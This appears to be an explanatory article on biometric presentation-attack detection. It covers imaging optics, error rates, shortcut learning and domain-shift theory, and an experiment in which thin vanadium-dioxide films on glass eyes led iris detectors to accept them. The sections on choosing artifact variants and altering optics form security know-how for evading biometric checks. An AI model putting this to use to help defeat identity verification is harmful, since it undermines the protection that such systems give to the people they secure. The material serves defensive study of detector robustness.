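# Do presentation-attack detectors fail when an artifact's optical properties are changed?

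## How presentation-attack detectors see an artifact and how they are scored

A biometric system recognises people by a bodily trait such as the face, fingerprint or iris. A presentation attack tries to make such a system decide wrongly by showing its sensor an artifact or an altered trait. Artifacts, which are called presentation attack instruments in the standards, include printed irises, silicone fingers and masks. A presentation-attack detector is a classifier that decides whether a living person or an artifact is in front of the sensor. A bona fide presentation is a normal presentation by a living person who does not mean to deceive anyone.

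Boyd, Speth and colleagues (2022), in *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, date the first successful attacks on commercial iris systems, with irises printed on paper, to 2002, a year after several large airports began using the technology. Most detectors today are neural networks, which developers train on images of living people and of whatever artifacts they have collected. Attackers can go beyond that collection by changing how an artifact reflects, absorbs or transmits light, and the detector may no longer recognise it as an artifact.

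Optics matter only for presentation attacks, which are attacks at the sensor. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) lists seven points at which someone can attack a biometric system. Six of them, such as the database and the matching software, lie behind the sensor. Presentation attacks worry operators in large part because, unlike attacks at those six points, they don't require access to the inside of the system.

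### From illumination to decision

The iris detector D-NetPAD, by Sharma and Ross, is one of five that Boyd and colleagues tested, and its steps are typical. Small lamps illuminate the eye with near-infrared light (about 700–1,000 nm), which is just beyond what people can see. The camera records the reflected light as a grey image of 640 by 480 pixels. Software locates the iris, crops the image to it and resizes the result to 224 by 224 pixels. The network turns these roughly 50,000 pixel values into a single score, where 0 means a bona fide presentation and 1 means an attack.

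A threshold converts the score into a decision. Sharma and Ross set theirs at 0.4 using their own training images, so a presentation that scores 0.55 is classified as an attack and one that scores 0.30 as bona fide. Boyd and colleagues ran the network at 0.4 and at their own threshold, where it rejected 0.2% of the bona fide images in their validation set. They wanted to see how much the images used to set the threshold affect results on new data.

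Fingerprint detectors follow the same steps but crop the image differently. *Fingerprint Spoof Buster* (Chugh, Cao and Jain, 2017) describes a detector that finds the minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, and cuts a patch of 96 by 96 pixels around each. A fingerprint yields about 48 patches on average. The network scores each patch from 0 to 1, and the print's score is the mean of its patch scores. One living finger in their data scored 0.06 and a silicone copy of it scored 0.99. Chugh and colleagues chose patches because shrinking a whole print to the size that standard networks accept loses fine detail. In images from some fingerprint readers, it also leaves the ridges covering less than a tenth of the original image's area.

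Both examples are software-based detectors, which use the image the recognition system already needs. Hardware-based detectors add a device that measures something else, such as blood flow or extra wavelengths. A change in an artifact's material can affect a software-based detector's decision only by changing pixel values, which may raise or lower the score.

### Detecting an attack and matching an identity

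A complete system has a detector, which decides whether a presentation is bona fide, and a matcher, which decides whether the trait belongs to the enrolled person. The lecture *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Marcel, 2025) treats them as separate components, each with its own errors, whose scores can be combined into one decision. Matchers alone offer little protection. In one set of Marcel's examples, three face-recognition networks accepted between 97.0% and 99.9% of attacks. The networks that recognized faces better were also more vulnerable, since a network that is good at finding a person's features also finds them in a good copy. In another set, four face systems accepted 88.5% to 95.0% of attacks on their own and 2.57% to 5.74% when their scores were combined with a detector's.

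An impostor has to get past both the detector and the matcher. If a detector accepts 60% of a certain kind of print and the matcher independently matches half of the prints to the intended victim, 30% of attempts succeed. The share that matches can vary a great deal with the equipment. Czajka and Bowyer (2018), in *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition*, report a 2006 experiment in which one commercial iris camera matched printed irises to the right person in 15.6% of cases, while another model from the same maker did so in 86.7%.

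A concealer, who wants to avoid recognition, needs the matcher to fail. Textured contact lenses are the usual example, because their pattern covers much of the natural iris. *Open Source Iris Recognition Hardware and Software with Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) reports that when people wore such lenses, the comparison scores between two images of the same eye shifted towards the scores for different people's eyes. For a concealer, the detector is the only obstacle, so its error rate is close to the attack's success rate.

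Error rates in the detection literature measure only the detector unless a paper states otherwise. A high rate of missed attacks shows that the detector failed, but the matcher might still have rejected the same presentations.

### The imaging equation

To a first approximation, the value of one pixel is

p = ∫ E(λ) · R(λ) · S(λ) dλ

Here λ is the wavelength, E(λ) is the strength of the illumination at that wavelength, R(λ) is the surface's reflectance (the fraction of incoming light it sends back towards the camera) and S(λ) is the sensitivity of the sensor, including any filter in front of it. The integral adds up the product of E, R and S over all wavelengths.

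Because the three factors multiply, a wavelength contributes nothing if any of them is zero there. An iris camera with near-infrared lamps and a filter against daylight therefore does not record an artifact's visible colour. Two prints can look different to a person but give the same image, or the reverse. Marcel notes that prints and masks coloured with non-metallic inks should be barely visible in near infrared. These inks form the picture a person sees but hardly change R(λ) at the wavelengths the camera uses.

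The integral also reduces a whole spectrum to one number. Suppose a camera responds equally at 800 and 900 nm under equal illumination. A material that reflects 60% at 800 nm and 20% at 900 nm gives the same pixel value as one that reflects 40% at both, since each pair adds up to 80. No software can tell the two materials apart from that value. A second exposure at 800 nm alone would separate them, because the first material reflects 60% there and the second reflects 40%. Multispectral sensors work on this principle.

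Illumination and reflectance are similarly hard to separate. Halving R everywhere has the same effect on the pixels as halving E, so a uniformly darker artifact resembles a normal one under weaker light. A classifier can still use differences between parts of the image, such as the iris and the white of the eye, because they remain after such a change.

R(λ) summarizes several things that happen to light at a surface. The material reflects part of the light, absorbs part of it as heat and lets the rest through (transmission). At each wavelength the three fractions add up to one, so if one changes, at least one of the others must too. Transmission is important for anything thin or transparent. When a clear layer covers a fingertip, for example, some of the recorded light comes from the living skin underneath.

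Gloss describes how much a surface reflects light in one direction, like a mirror, rather than spreading it evenly. On a glossy surface, the R in the equation depends on the positions of the lamp and camera, and moving either can make a highlight appear or vanish. Scattering is the redirection of light inside a material. Light that enters skin scatters beneath the surface and emerges some distance away, which softens fine shadows. The refractive index measures how much a material slows light, and so how sharply light bends on entering it. This determines how light behaves at the glass plate of a fingerprint reader. In *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Fingerprint Biometrics*, Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues (2023) attribute the detectable differences between real and fake prints to such properties, because a finger absorbs, reflects, scatters and refracts light in a way that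 silicone, gelatin or glycerin do not reproduce.

### Why iris cameras use near infrared

Melanin, the pigment of the iris, absorbs much of the visible light that reaches it. A dark brown iris therefore shows little texture in an ordinary photograph, and software may have trouble finding the edge of the pupil. Czajka and Bowyer explain that a near-infrared camera can record the texture about equally well in everyone. Matching is also much more accurate in near infrared. The best near-infrared matchers they cite wrongly reject fewer than 1% of genuine comparisons while wrongly accepting one impostor in 100,000. A visible-light experiment they cite gave an equal error rate of just over 13%, even though both pictures of each eye were taken in the same indoor session.

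Commercial systems therefore use illumination between 700 and 900 nm, the range that Boyd and colleagues take from the international standard for iris images. Within that range, a lamp at 750 nm and a lamp at 850 nm sample different parts of an artifact's spectrum. Boyd and colleagues merged images from 26 public collections and did not check the wavelength for every source. A detector trained on such a mixture is trained on images taken under several versions of E(λ), usually without labels to distinguish them.

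### How an optical fingerprint reader forms its image

An optical fingerprint reader separates ridges from valleys by means of refraction. The finger rests on a glass prism, and a camera photographs it from below, through the glass. Engelsma, Cao and Jain (2017), in *RaspiReader*, give the geometry for a reader of their own design. Glass has a refractive index of about 1.5 and air of 1.0, and the critical angle between them is

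θ = arcsin(1.0 / 1.5) = 41.8°

measured from the line at right angles to the surface. Light that reaches the surface from inside the glass at a steeper slant than this cannot get out and reflects completely. The same limit applies to light coming in: rays that enter the glass from air all bend to within 41.8° of the perpendicular.

Engelsma and colleagues place one camera at 45°, just outside that limit. Where a ridge touches the glass, there is no air gap, so light scattered by the skin can enter the glass at any angle, including 45°. Light from a valley crosses air first, so none of it reaches this camera. Ridges therefore appear bright and valleys dark, with the high contrast that matching requires. This arrangement is called frustrated total internal reflection. A second camera at 10° receives light from both ridges and valleys and effectively takes a colour photograph of the fingertip.

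The high-contrast image mainly records where something touches the glass, so any solid that touches it in a ridge pattern produces an image of ridges. The material's optical properties affect how bright the ridges are and how their edges look. Commercial readers remove much of this evidence by converting colour to grey, raising the contrast and rescaling the image before they output it. Engelsma and colleagues found that living and fake fingers that look plainly different to the eye can look very similar in a commercial reader's output.

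### Error rates and thresholds

The terms for detector errors come from ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection*, whose second edition replaced the 2017 edition in January 2023. The two main error rates are APCER and BPCER. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the detector accepts as bona fide, so a high APCER means weak security. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide presentations that the detector rejects as attacks, which inconveniences legitimate users.

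Suppose that, in a laboratory test, a detector accepts 50 of 1,000 attacks made with one type of artifact and rejects 40 of 2,000 presentations by genuine users. The usual measures are then as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| APCER | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| BPCER | 40 / 2,000 | 2% |
| True detection rate (TDR), at a false detection rate (FDR) of 2% | 1 − 0.05 | 95% |
| Average of APCER and BPCER | (5% + 2%) / 2 | 3.5% |
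| Correct decisions among all decisions | (950 + 1,960) / 3,000 | 97% |

The share of correct decisions is the least informative of these measures because it depends on the mix of attacks and genuine presentations in the test. With only 100 attacks, it would rise to 97.9% even if both error rates stayed the same.

APCER and BPCER both depend on the threshold. If high scores indicate attacks, lowering the threshold detects more artifacts but also rejects more genuine users. Each pair of rates is therefore one point on a curve, and two detectors can be compared only at the same APCER or the same BPCER, or by a summary of the curve that both papers report.

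One such summary is the detection equal error rate (D-EER), which Gomez-Barrero (2020), in *Presentation Attack Detection and Unknown Attacks*, defines as the operating point where APCER equals BPCER. For the detector in the table, it must lie between 2% and 5%, since lowering the threshold brings the APCER down from 5% and the BPCER up from 2% until they meet. The D-EER is 0% when the scores separate attacks from genuine presentations perfectly and 50% when they carry no information. It is useful for comparing detectors, but researchers compute it by finding the crossing point on the test data. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, without access to future attacks, so the error rates in use can be much higher than the D-EER.

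Many American papers instead fix the false detection rate (FDR) and report the true detection rate (TDR) at that setting. *Intra and Cross-spectrum Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) states that TDR equals 1 − APCER and FDR equals BPCER. A common setting is an FDR of 0.2%, which the American research programme ODIN required of Engelsma and colleagues. At a gate with 10,000 genuine users a day, a detector with that FDR would wrongly reject 20 of them, compared with 200 at the 2% in the table.

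A setting this strict can expose weaknesses that don't show up in averages. Engelsma and colleagues cite an earlier fingerprint detector that averaged 97.41% accuracy on a public test set but caught only 90.32% of attacks at an FDR of 1.0%, which is an APCER of nearly 10%. Strict settings also rest on little data. With 2,000 bona fide presentations, an FDR of 0.2% allows only four rejections, so the threshold depends on a few unusual images.

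### One rate for each attack type

ISO/IEC defines the APCER for a single species of attack instrument, which is a class of artifacts made by the same method but carrying different people's traits. "Attack type" here means such a species. For example, fake fingerprints made in the same way from the same material belong to one attack type, even if their ridge patterns differ.

Averaging APCER across attack types can hide a type that the detector often misses. A detector might have an APCER of 1% on each of nine types and 60% on a tenth. Its average is (9 × 1% + 60%) / 10 = 6.9%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth type gets past the detector three times in five. Pooling the presentations from all types can lower the figure further. If the laboratory tested the nine types 100 times each and the tenth only ten times, 15 of 910 attacks got through, and the pooled rate is 1.6%.

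ISO/IEC discusses a similar case with two systems and ten attack types. The first system catches every presentation of nine types and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%, while the second catches 85% of each type. The first system has the higher average but is worse in a security analysis, because an attacker who learns of this weakness can use the tenth type every time. It would be better only if something else kept attackers from using that type. Evaluators therefore rate each type separately, and the standard includes a figure for the most successful type within a given level of attacker skill and resources.

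A low APCER on one type is also limited evidence. A detector that catches all 100 presentations of a type may still have a true error rate of up to about 3% on it, by the usual 95% confidence bound. That bound assumes the presentations are independent, which repeated images of one artifact are not. A more serious limit, which ISO/IEC warns about, is that error rates measured on one set of artifacts do not carry over to another. In fingerprint recognition, properties such as thickness, moisture, age and the mixture of materials can strongly affect a detector's output. According to the standard, these properties make it easy to define tens of thousands of types from current materials alone. An artifact with altered optics may therefore count as a new type even when its shape and pattern are old.

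Some artifacts never reach the detector because the reader captures no image of them. Chugh and colleagues used a commercial multispectral fingerprint reader that produced no image of fake fingers made from orange modelling dough. ISO/IEC has separate measures for such cases, a non-response rate and an acquisition rate. The APCER reported for the same reader will differ depending on whether a paper leaves out the missing images or counts them as detected attacks.

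### Closed-set, open-set and leave-one-out tests

A closed-set test uses new images, but every attack type in them also appeared in training. An open-set test includes attack types that did not appear in training. A test whose images are kept secret is still closed-set if every participant has trained on all the attack types in it.

The leave-one-out test is a systematic way to run open-set tests with a limited collection. The researcher trains the detector on all attack types but one, tests it on the withheld type, and repeats this for each type. Boyd and colleagues did so with seven types and 458,790 iris images. One type, printed pictures of eyes wearing textured contact lenses, overlaps with both paper prints and textured lenses. Whenever they withheld either of those, they also withheld the mixed type, and when they withheld the mixed type, they removed paper prints and textured lenses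 from training. Otherwise, the detector would have been trained on another form of the supposedly unseen attack.

How open such a test is depends on how finely the researcher divides the types. If "textured contact lens" is one type, withholding it from training removes every brand. If the test set contains only lens designs that also occur in training, the test is effectively closed. Czajka and Bowyer note that early papers with near-perfect results on textured lenses generally had this flaw. Gomez-Barrero presents fingerprint tests that withhold whole groups: complete fake fingers, opaque overlays and transparent overlays. Opaque and transparent overlays differ optically, in how much light reaches the skin and comes back.

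Most withheld types differ from the training types in several respects at once. A glass eye and a paper print differ in shape, surface, sharpness and spectrum, so an experimenter cannot tell from a higher APCER on one of them which difference caused it. To attribute an error to optics, the experimenter has to keep the artifact's shape and pattern the same and change only what the material does to light.

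## Why a change in an artifact can escape a trained detector

Training adjusts a detector until it classifies the training examples correctly. Many rules can be equally accurate on those examples but classify inputs unlike them differently. An artifact with altered optical properties may be such an input, and whether the detector catches it then depends on which rule training happened to produce.

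### Two rules that agree on the training data

Suppose a detector measures the texture and glare in an image, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Texture is the strength of fine patterns such as printer dots, and glare is the strength of mirror-like highlights. The detector multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds the results, and rejects any presentation that scores above 0.4. It was trained on one genuine sample and one known artifact.

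A glare-heavy rule computes 0.2 × texture + 0.8 × glare. A balanced rule computes 0.5 × texture + 0.5 × glare.

| Presentation | Texture | Glare | Score, glare-heavy rule | Score, balanced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine sample | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Known artifact | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Same artifact, glare removed | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Both rules separate the training samples by a wide margin. Removing the glare makes the glare-heavy rule accept the artifact, but the balanced rule still narrowly rejects it.

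These are two rules out of infinitely many. If w is the weight on glare and 1 − w the weight on texture, the genuine sample scores 0.2 − 0.1w and the known artifact scores 0.8 + 0.1w, so every w from 0 to 1 separates them. The artifact without glare scores 0.8 − 0.7w, which is above 0.4 only if w is below 4/7, or about 0.57. Accuracy on the training data is the same for every w, so it gives no reason to prefer one below 4/7. A training procedure that favours a wide gap between the scores of the genuine sample and the known artifact would increase w, because the gap is 0.6 + 0.2w.

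The direction of the change matters too. Extra glare would raise the artifact's score under both rules and make it easier to catch.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The networks had similar held-out accuracy but behaved differently in stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one aspect of a classifier. Their cases come from computer vision, medicine and language processing rather than biometrics. If detectors behave the same way, testing one trained copy on altered artifacts gives little information about a copy trained with a different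 seed, so a careful experimenter would train several.

Some failures are not a matter of chance, because the most accurate classifier on the training data has to rely on a misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from underspecification. They cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improved accuracy because they reflected a doctor's judgement, so any network trained for accuracy on those pictures would tend to rely on them. Something similar would happen in the toy case if some training artifacts had a texture as fine as skin. A rule that used only texture would miss those artifacts, so every accurate rule would have to use glare.

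### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new images with the same layout. When they moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify by position.

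At least three rules solve that training set: one based on shape, one on position and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No test on images with the same layout can distinguish them. A closed-set test of a detector has the same problem. If every artifact in both the training and test images is glossy, a rule based on gloss and a rule based on finer signs of printing can get the same APCER.

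Networks often rely on such cues because, according to Geirhos and colleagues, the most common training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Some of the resulting decision rules depend on a single pixel and ignore all other evidence. More data of the same kind does not reliably help, because large datasets also contain systematic biases.

Unlike the position of a star, glare is a real optical property of the artifact, so it is useful evidence for a detector. It becomes a shortcut when the detector relies on glare alone and therefore classifies a matt print as living skin.

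A detector that performs worse on new data has not necessarily learned a shortcut. Costa-Pazo, Jiménez-Cabello and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Presentation Attack Detection*, write that face detectors' error rates rise by an order of magnitude when the detectors are tested on a dataset they were not trained on. But the datasets differ in many ways at once, including the cameras, attacks, lighting and face sizes. One that they list was recorded with a laptop webcam, and another with six phones. As they point out, an overall error rate does not show which of these differences caused the drop in performance.

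*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detecting fake voices, draws the same distinction more formally. Domain shift, a change in the mix of conditions between training and use, degrades almost any model, so a drop in performance doesn't show that the model learned the wrong features. A model that relies on a shortcut fails more selectively, on new attacks that lack the cue it learned. To diagnose a shortcut, the experimenter has to change the suspected cue while preserving whatever makes the recording genuine or fake, just as a test of optics has to leave an artifact's shape and pattern unchanged. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists such perturbations as one of four approaches to detecting shortcuts, alongside checks on a model's performance, methods for explaining its decisions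 and causal analysis.

### Open-space risk

A theory related to shortcuts concerns how much of the feature space a rule accepts without evidence. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) starts from the observation that a linear classifier divides the space into two halves and gives everything on one side the same label, however far it lies from any training sample. In the paper's illustration, a classifier trained to separate dogs from birds and frogs labels a raccoon as a dog, because nothing limits how far the "dog" label extends.

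They define open-space risk as

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. S is a large region containing all the positive training samples, and O is the open space within it, far from known data. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. *Toward Open Set Recognition* leaves the exact boundary of O to the modeller. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) reviews one later definition, in which a point is in open space if it is farther than a chosen radius r from every training sample.

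For a presentation-attack detector, the class of interest is bona fide presentations. In the toy case, let S be the whole square of possible feature values and r be 0.1. The glare-heavy rule accepts 37.5% of the square, the balanced rule accepts 32%, and the disc of radius r around the genuine sample covers about 3.1%. The open-space risk is therefore (37.5 − 3.1) / 37.5 = 92% for the glare-heavy rule and (32 − 3.1) / 32 = 90% for the balanced one. The two risks are almost equal, even though one rule accepts the artifact without glare and the other rejects it.

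Open-space risk measures how much unexamined feature space a detector accepts. It does not measure whether a particular artifact will fall there. It also weights all of that space equally, even though real materials can produce only some combinations of features, and much of the accepted region may not match any artifact that someone could make.

Scheirer and colleagues reduce the open-space risk by adding a second boundary, so that the classifier accepts a slab instead of a half-space, and they balance this risk against errors on the training data. The balance is necessary because a very tight boundary rejects genuine users whose images differ slightly from the training samples. One-class detectors, which learn only from bona fide presentations, have this problem. *Confidence Aware Learning for Reliable Face Anti-spoofing* (2024) reports that they tend to mistake a new camera or setting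 for an attack.

*Open Set Fingerprint Spoof Detection Across Novel Fabrication Materials* (Rattani, Scheirer and Ross, 2015) treats fake-finger detection as an open-set problem because detectors trained on a fixed set of materials perform significantly worse on new ones.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

The best-known mathematical result on such changes is an upper bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. A domain here is a distribution of inputs together with their correct labels. The source domain supplies the training data, and the target domain is where the classifier has to work. For a detector, the source might contain living people and known artifacts, and the target living people and altered artifacts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in a class of rules H satisfies

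ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D(U_S, U_T) + 4 √[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The left side, ε_T(h), is the share of target inputs that h classifies wrongly. The terms on the right are as follows.

- ε_S(h) is the error of h in the source domain, which an ordinary closed-set test estimates.
- D(U_S, U_T) is the divergence between unlabelled samples from the two domains. For any two rules in H, one can count how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of rules.
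- The square-root term allows for chance in the samples. Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain and d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different patterns of labels its rules can produce.
- λ is the smallest combined error, source plus target, that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no one rule does well in both domains, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to give a good detector for the target.

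The proof compares h with the rule that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most that rule's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs. This rate exceeds the rate on source inputs by at most half the divergence. On source inputs, they disagree only where at least one is wrong, so the source rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the allowance for chance.

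The toy case shows what the bound can and cannot say. Let H contain the rules for all w from 0 to 1, and let half the presentations in each domain be genuine. In the source domain, every rule is right, so ε_S is zero and no two rules disagree. In the target domain, which contains the artifact without glare, the glare-heavy and balanced rules disagree on half the presentations. The divergence is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1. The balanced rule makes no errors in either domain, so λ is zero. Leaving out the sampling term, the bound is

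ε_T(h) ≤ 0 + ½ × 1 + 0 = 50%

The glare-heavy rule accepts every altered artifact and rejects no genuine users, so its error is 50%, which is exactly this limit. The balanced rule has the same bound but an error of 0%, so a detector with a high upper bound on its error will not necessarily fail.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the same point with two examples. In both, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 except between 0.97 and 0.99, where it is 0. The permitted rules assign 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The most accurate cut-off is 0.97, which misclassifies only the inputs between 0.99 and 1, or 1% of the total. In use, however, all inputs fall in that range. If their correct label is 1, the trained rule is always wrong, and if it is 0, the rule is always right. The divergence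 is the same in both cases, and λ differs by only one percentage point, at 2% in the first and 1% in the second.

The same paper shows that neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough on its own to guarantee success, even when a learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data and the correct labels do not change between domains. In each case, any learning algorithm can face problems where its error is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. When both quantities are small, the bound does guarantee a low error. Theory can therefore support a claim that a detector will withstand some optical change, but only if the divergence between the altered artifacts and the old data is small and a single rule can classify both accurately.

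A developer can rarely establish this in practice. Estimating the divergence requires samples of the altered artifacts, which the developer does not have before an attack. The sampling term is also large. With 10,000 inputs from each domain, δ = 0.05 and a VC dimension of only 10, it is 0.57, which already exceeds the 50% error rate of random guessing. Networks with millions of weights generally have far higher VC dimensions, so the bound on their error exceeds 100% and does not rule out any error rate.

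### Ignored evidence and missing evidence

The artifact without glare still has a texture value of 0.8, four times that of the genuine sample, but the glare-heavy rule gives texture too little weight. Changing the training can fix this. If the developer adds the altered artifact to the training data as an attack, only rules with w below 0.57 classify all three samples correctly. Geirhos and colleagues also mention a modified training objective that can force a network to use all the available information.

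A different problem arises if the altered artifact and living tissue give the same sensor values. Objects that have different reflectance spectra but produce the same sensor response, like the two materials compared earlier at 800 and 900 nm, are called metamers. *Digital Color Imaging* gives the example of two fabrics that match under one light but not under another. *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (2024) states that a network trained on colour images cannot distinguish between spectra that produce identical images.

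Retraining cannot help if artifacts and living people produce exactly the same distribution of images, because any detector then accepts the same share of both. APCER equals 1 − BPCER, so a detector that rejects 0.2% of genuine users accepts 99.8% of the attacks, and the D-EER is 50%. If only 30% of an artifact's presentations follow the same distribution as genuine ones, the APCER at a BPCER of 0.2% still cannot fall below about 30%, whatever the classifier.

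The remedy is a new measurement, such as an image at a second wavelength. *Spherical sampling methods for the calculation of metamer mismatch volumes* (2019) notes that two metamers may stop matching when the illumination or the sensor's sensitivity changes. But a badly chosen second wavelength may also hide the difference.

How often metamers matter for biometrics is an open question. They are relatively rare in everyday scenes, according to *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction*, but an attacker chooses materials deliberately. *Off the Planckian Locus* (2025), a study of colour cameras, notes that metamers are more common under narrow-band light. Near-infrared iris cameras often use such light and record one value per pixel instead of three, so different materials are more likely to match.

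However, a detector sees a whole image, and a match at one pixel does not guarantee a match everywhere. *Spectral reflectance estimation from one RGB image using self-interreflections* (2018) considers two surfaces that give exactly the same camera response when flat. When the surfaces bend, some light bounces from one side to the other before it reaches the camera, and it becomes almost impossible for every point to match, because light reflected twice depends on the square of the reflectance. In the earlier pair of materials, one reflects 60% and 20% at the two wavelengths and the other reflects 40% at both. After two reflections, the first returns 36% and 4%, a total of 40, and the second returns 16% at each wavelength, a total of 32. Shape, highlights and fine texture would also have to match.

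Processing that discards colour or fine detail, as in many fingerprint readers, can also make two different recordings identical. Developers can then solve the problem by keeping the original data, without buying new hardware.

To find out whether the sensor fails to record the difference between altered artifacts and genuine samples or the detector fails to use it, researchers can train a new classifier on labelled images of both from the same sensor. If the classifier can separate new images of the two, the images contain a difference that the old detector did not use. If it can't, the artifacts may be metamers, which differ physically from genuine samples but produce the same sensor readings. The classifier may also be too weak or have had too few training examples.

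### Choosing among variants

The APCER for a single attack type, like an average over several types, can be low even if the detector often accepts one variant. An attacker who can compare variants can choose that one. Suppose the toy artifact's glare is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 and its texture is always 0.8. The glare-heavy rule accepts the quarter of these artifacts with glare below 0.3, so its APCER over the whole set is 25%. The APCER rises to 100% if an attacker presents only artifacts from that quarter.

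Choosing among variants helps an attacker only if some consistently get through more often than others. For example, twenty variants could have an average APCER of 5% because each gets through 5% of the time. A variant that succeeded once would then still have only a 5% chance on its next attempt. The average would also be 5% if one variant always got through and the other nineteen never did, but an attacker who found that variant would succeed every time. Presenting each variant repeatedly would show which case applies.

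The more variants of an artifact there are, the more likely it is that the detector consistently accepts at least one. If each variant has an independent 5% chance of being consistently accepted, the probability that at least one of twenty is accepted is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Assuming independence favors the attacker, because variants of one material resemble each other. If the detector accepts either all twenty or none, the probability stays at 5%.

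Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that change a classifier's decision, as tests on the worst-case data for a particular model. Trying variants of an artifact is a crude version of this search, and it requires feedback on which variants the detector accepts. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test as many as they like, but at a supervised gate each rejected attempt risks discovery, and the artifact must also produce the match result the attacker wants.

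## The experiment that changed the near-infrared optics of artificial eyes

Jauhari, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Iris Presentation Attack*, tested two iris detectors on glass eyes that both normally detect, after adding thin films to change how the eyes' surface transmits near-infrared light. In the worst condition, one detector accepted all ten images and the other accepted six. The films also added edges and reflections, so the errors could come from the change in transmission, the new surface pattern or both.

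### The two detectors

D-NetPAD and IrisTL-PAD both come from Michigan State University, where Jauhari and colleagues also work. Each is a network first trained to classify everyday photographs and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on cropped iris images. D-NetPAD uses DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. Sharma and Ross (2020) argue that the resulting mixture of coarse and fine features suits the irregular texture of an iris. IrisTL-PAD uses ResNet50, another standard image network.

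Artificial eyes made up a small part of both detectors' training sets. For D-NetPAD, Sharma and Ross list 554 images of artificial eyes and 554 of printed irises under transparent domes, so it had already trained on clear layers over a fake iris. IrisTL-PAD's training set had 263 images of artificial eyes among 7,352 attacks.

Jauhari and colleagues began with artificial eyes, an attack type that detectors handle well. On an earlier test set of 2,963 bona fide images and 352 attacks, D-NetPAD had a TDR of 98.58% and IrisTL-PAD 92.61%, both at an FDR of 0.2%, so they missed 5 and 26 attacks respectively. D-NetPAD's misses all involved one kind of contact lens, whose pattern lies at the outer edge of the iris, where cropping removed much of it. It therefore caught all 175 artificial eyes in the set. Chen and Ross (2021), in *An Explainable Attention-Guided Iris Presentation Attack Detector*,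 also found artificial eyes much easier to detect than patterned lenses, because an artificial eye can change the appearance of more than the iris.

The choice of threshold makes these results somewhat optimistic. Boyd and colleagues say that D-NetPAD's threshold of 0.40 came from training images, but Sharma and Ross report that they chose it on the test set, at the point where the FDR was 0.2%.

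D-NetPAD is also sensitive to the camera. On a public test set from a camera whose images look quite different, the trained network detected 28.63% of attacks at an FDR of 0.2%. After Sharma and Ross fine-tuned it on images from that camera, it detected 93.51%. The public set also contained new attack types, so the camera may not account for the whole difference.

Other versions of the two detectors served as baselines in the 2020 round of LivDet-Iris, an international competition. Das, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)*, report results for 541 images of artificial eyes and of printed or artificial eyes with a lens or dome on top. The APCER was 10.90% for IrisTL-PAD and 0.18% (one image) for D-NetPAD. Covering a fake iris with another layer is therefore not enough to defeat every detector of this kind. These versions used different networks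 and training data from those that Jauhari and colleagues tested, so the two sets of error rates are not directly comparable.

### Twelve conditions

The films that changed the optics were coated with vanadium dioxide, which researchers have studied for heat-regulating windows. Its infrared properties change abruptly near 68 °C. *Experimental Demonstration of Dynamic Thermal Regulation using Vanadium Dioxide Thin Films* (2020) describes a switch from a semi-transparent state with low losses to a more reflective state with higher losses. A coated film lets more near-infrared light through to the artificial eye and back to the camera below that temperature than above it.

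Jauhari and colleagues compared 12 conditions. One was the artificial eye without films, and another was the eye with clear plastic pieces on it. The other ten had clear films, coated films or both, in four layouts. The clear films were the same as the coated ones but without the vanadium dioxide.

For each condition, the researchers took ten images with one model of iris camera, varying the angle and the lighting. They also heated the films for some images. Six people took turns presenting the artificial eyes. None of the 120 images shows a living eye, so the experiment measures APCER but not BPCER.

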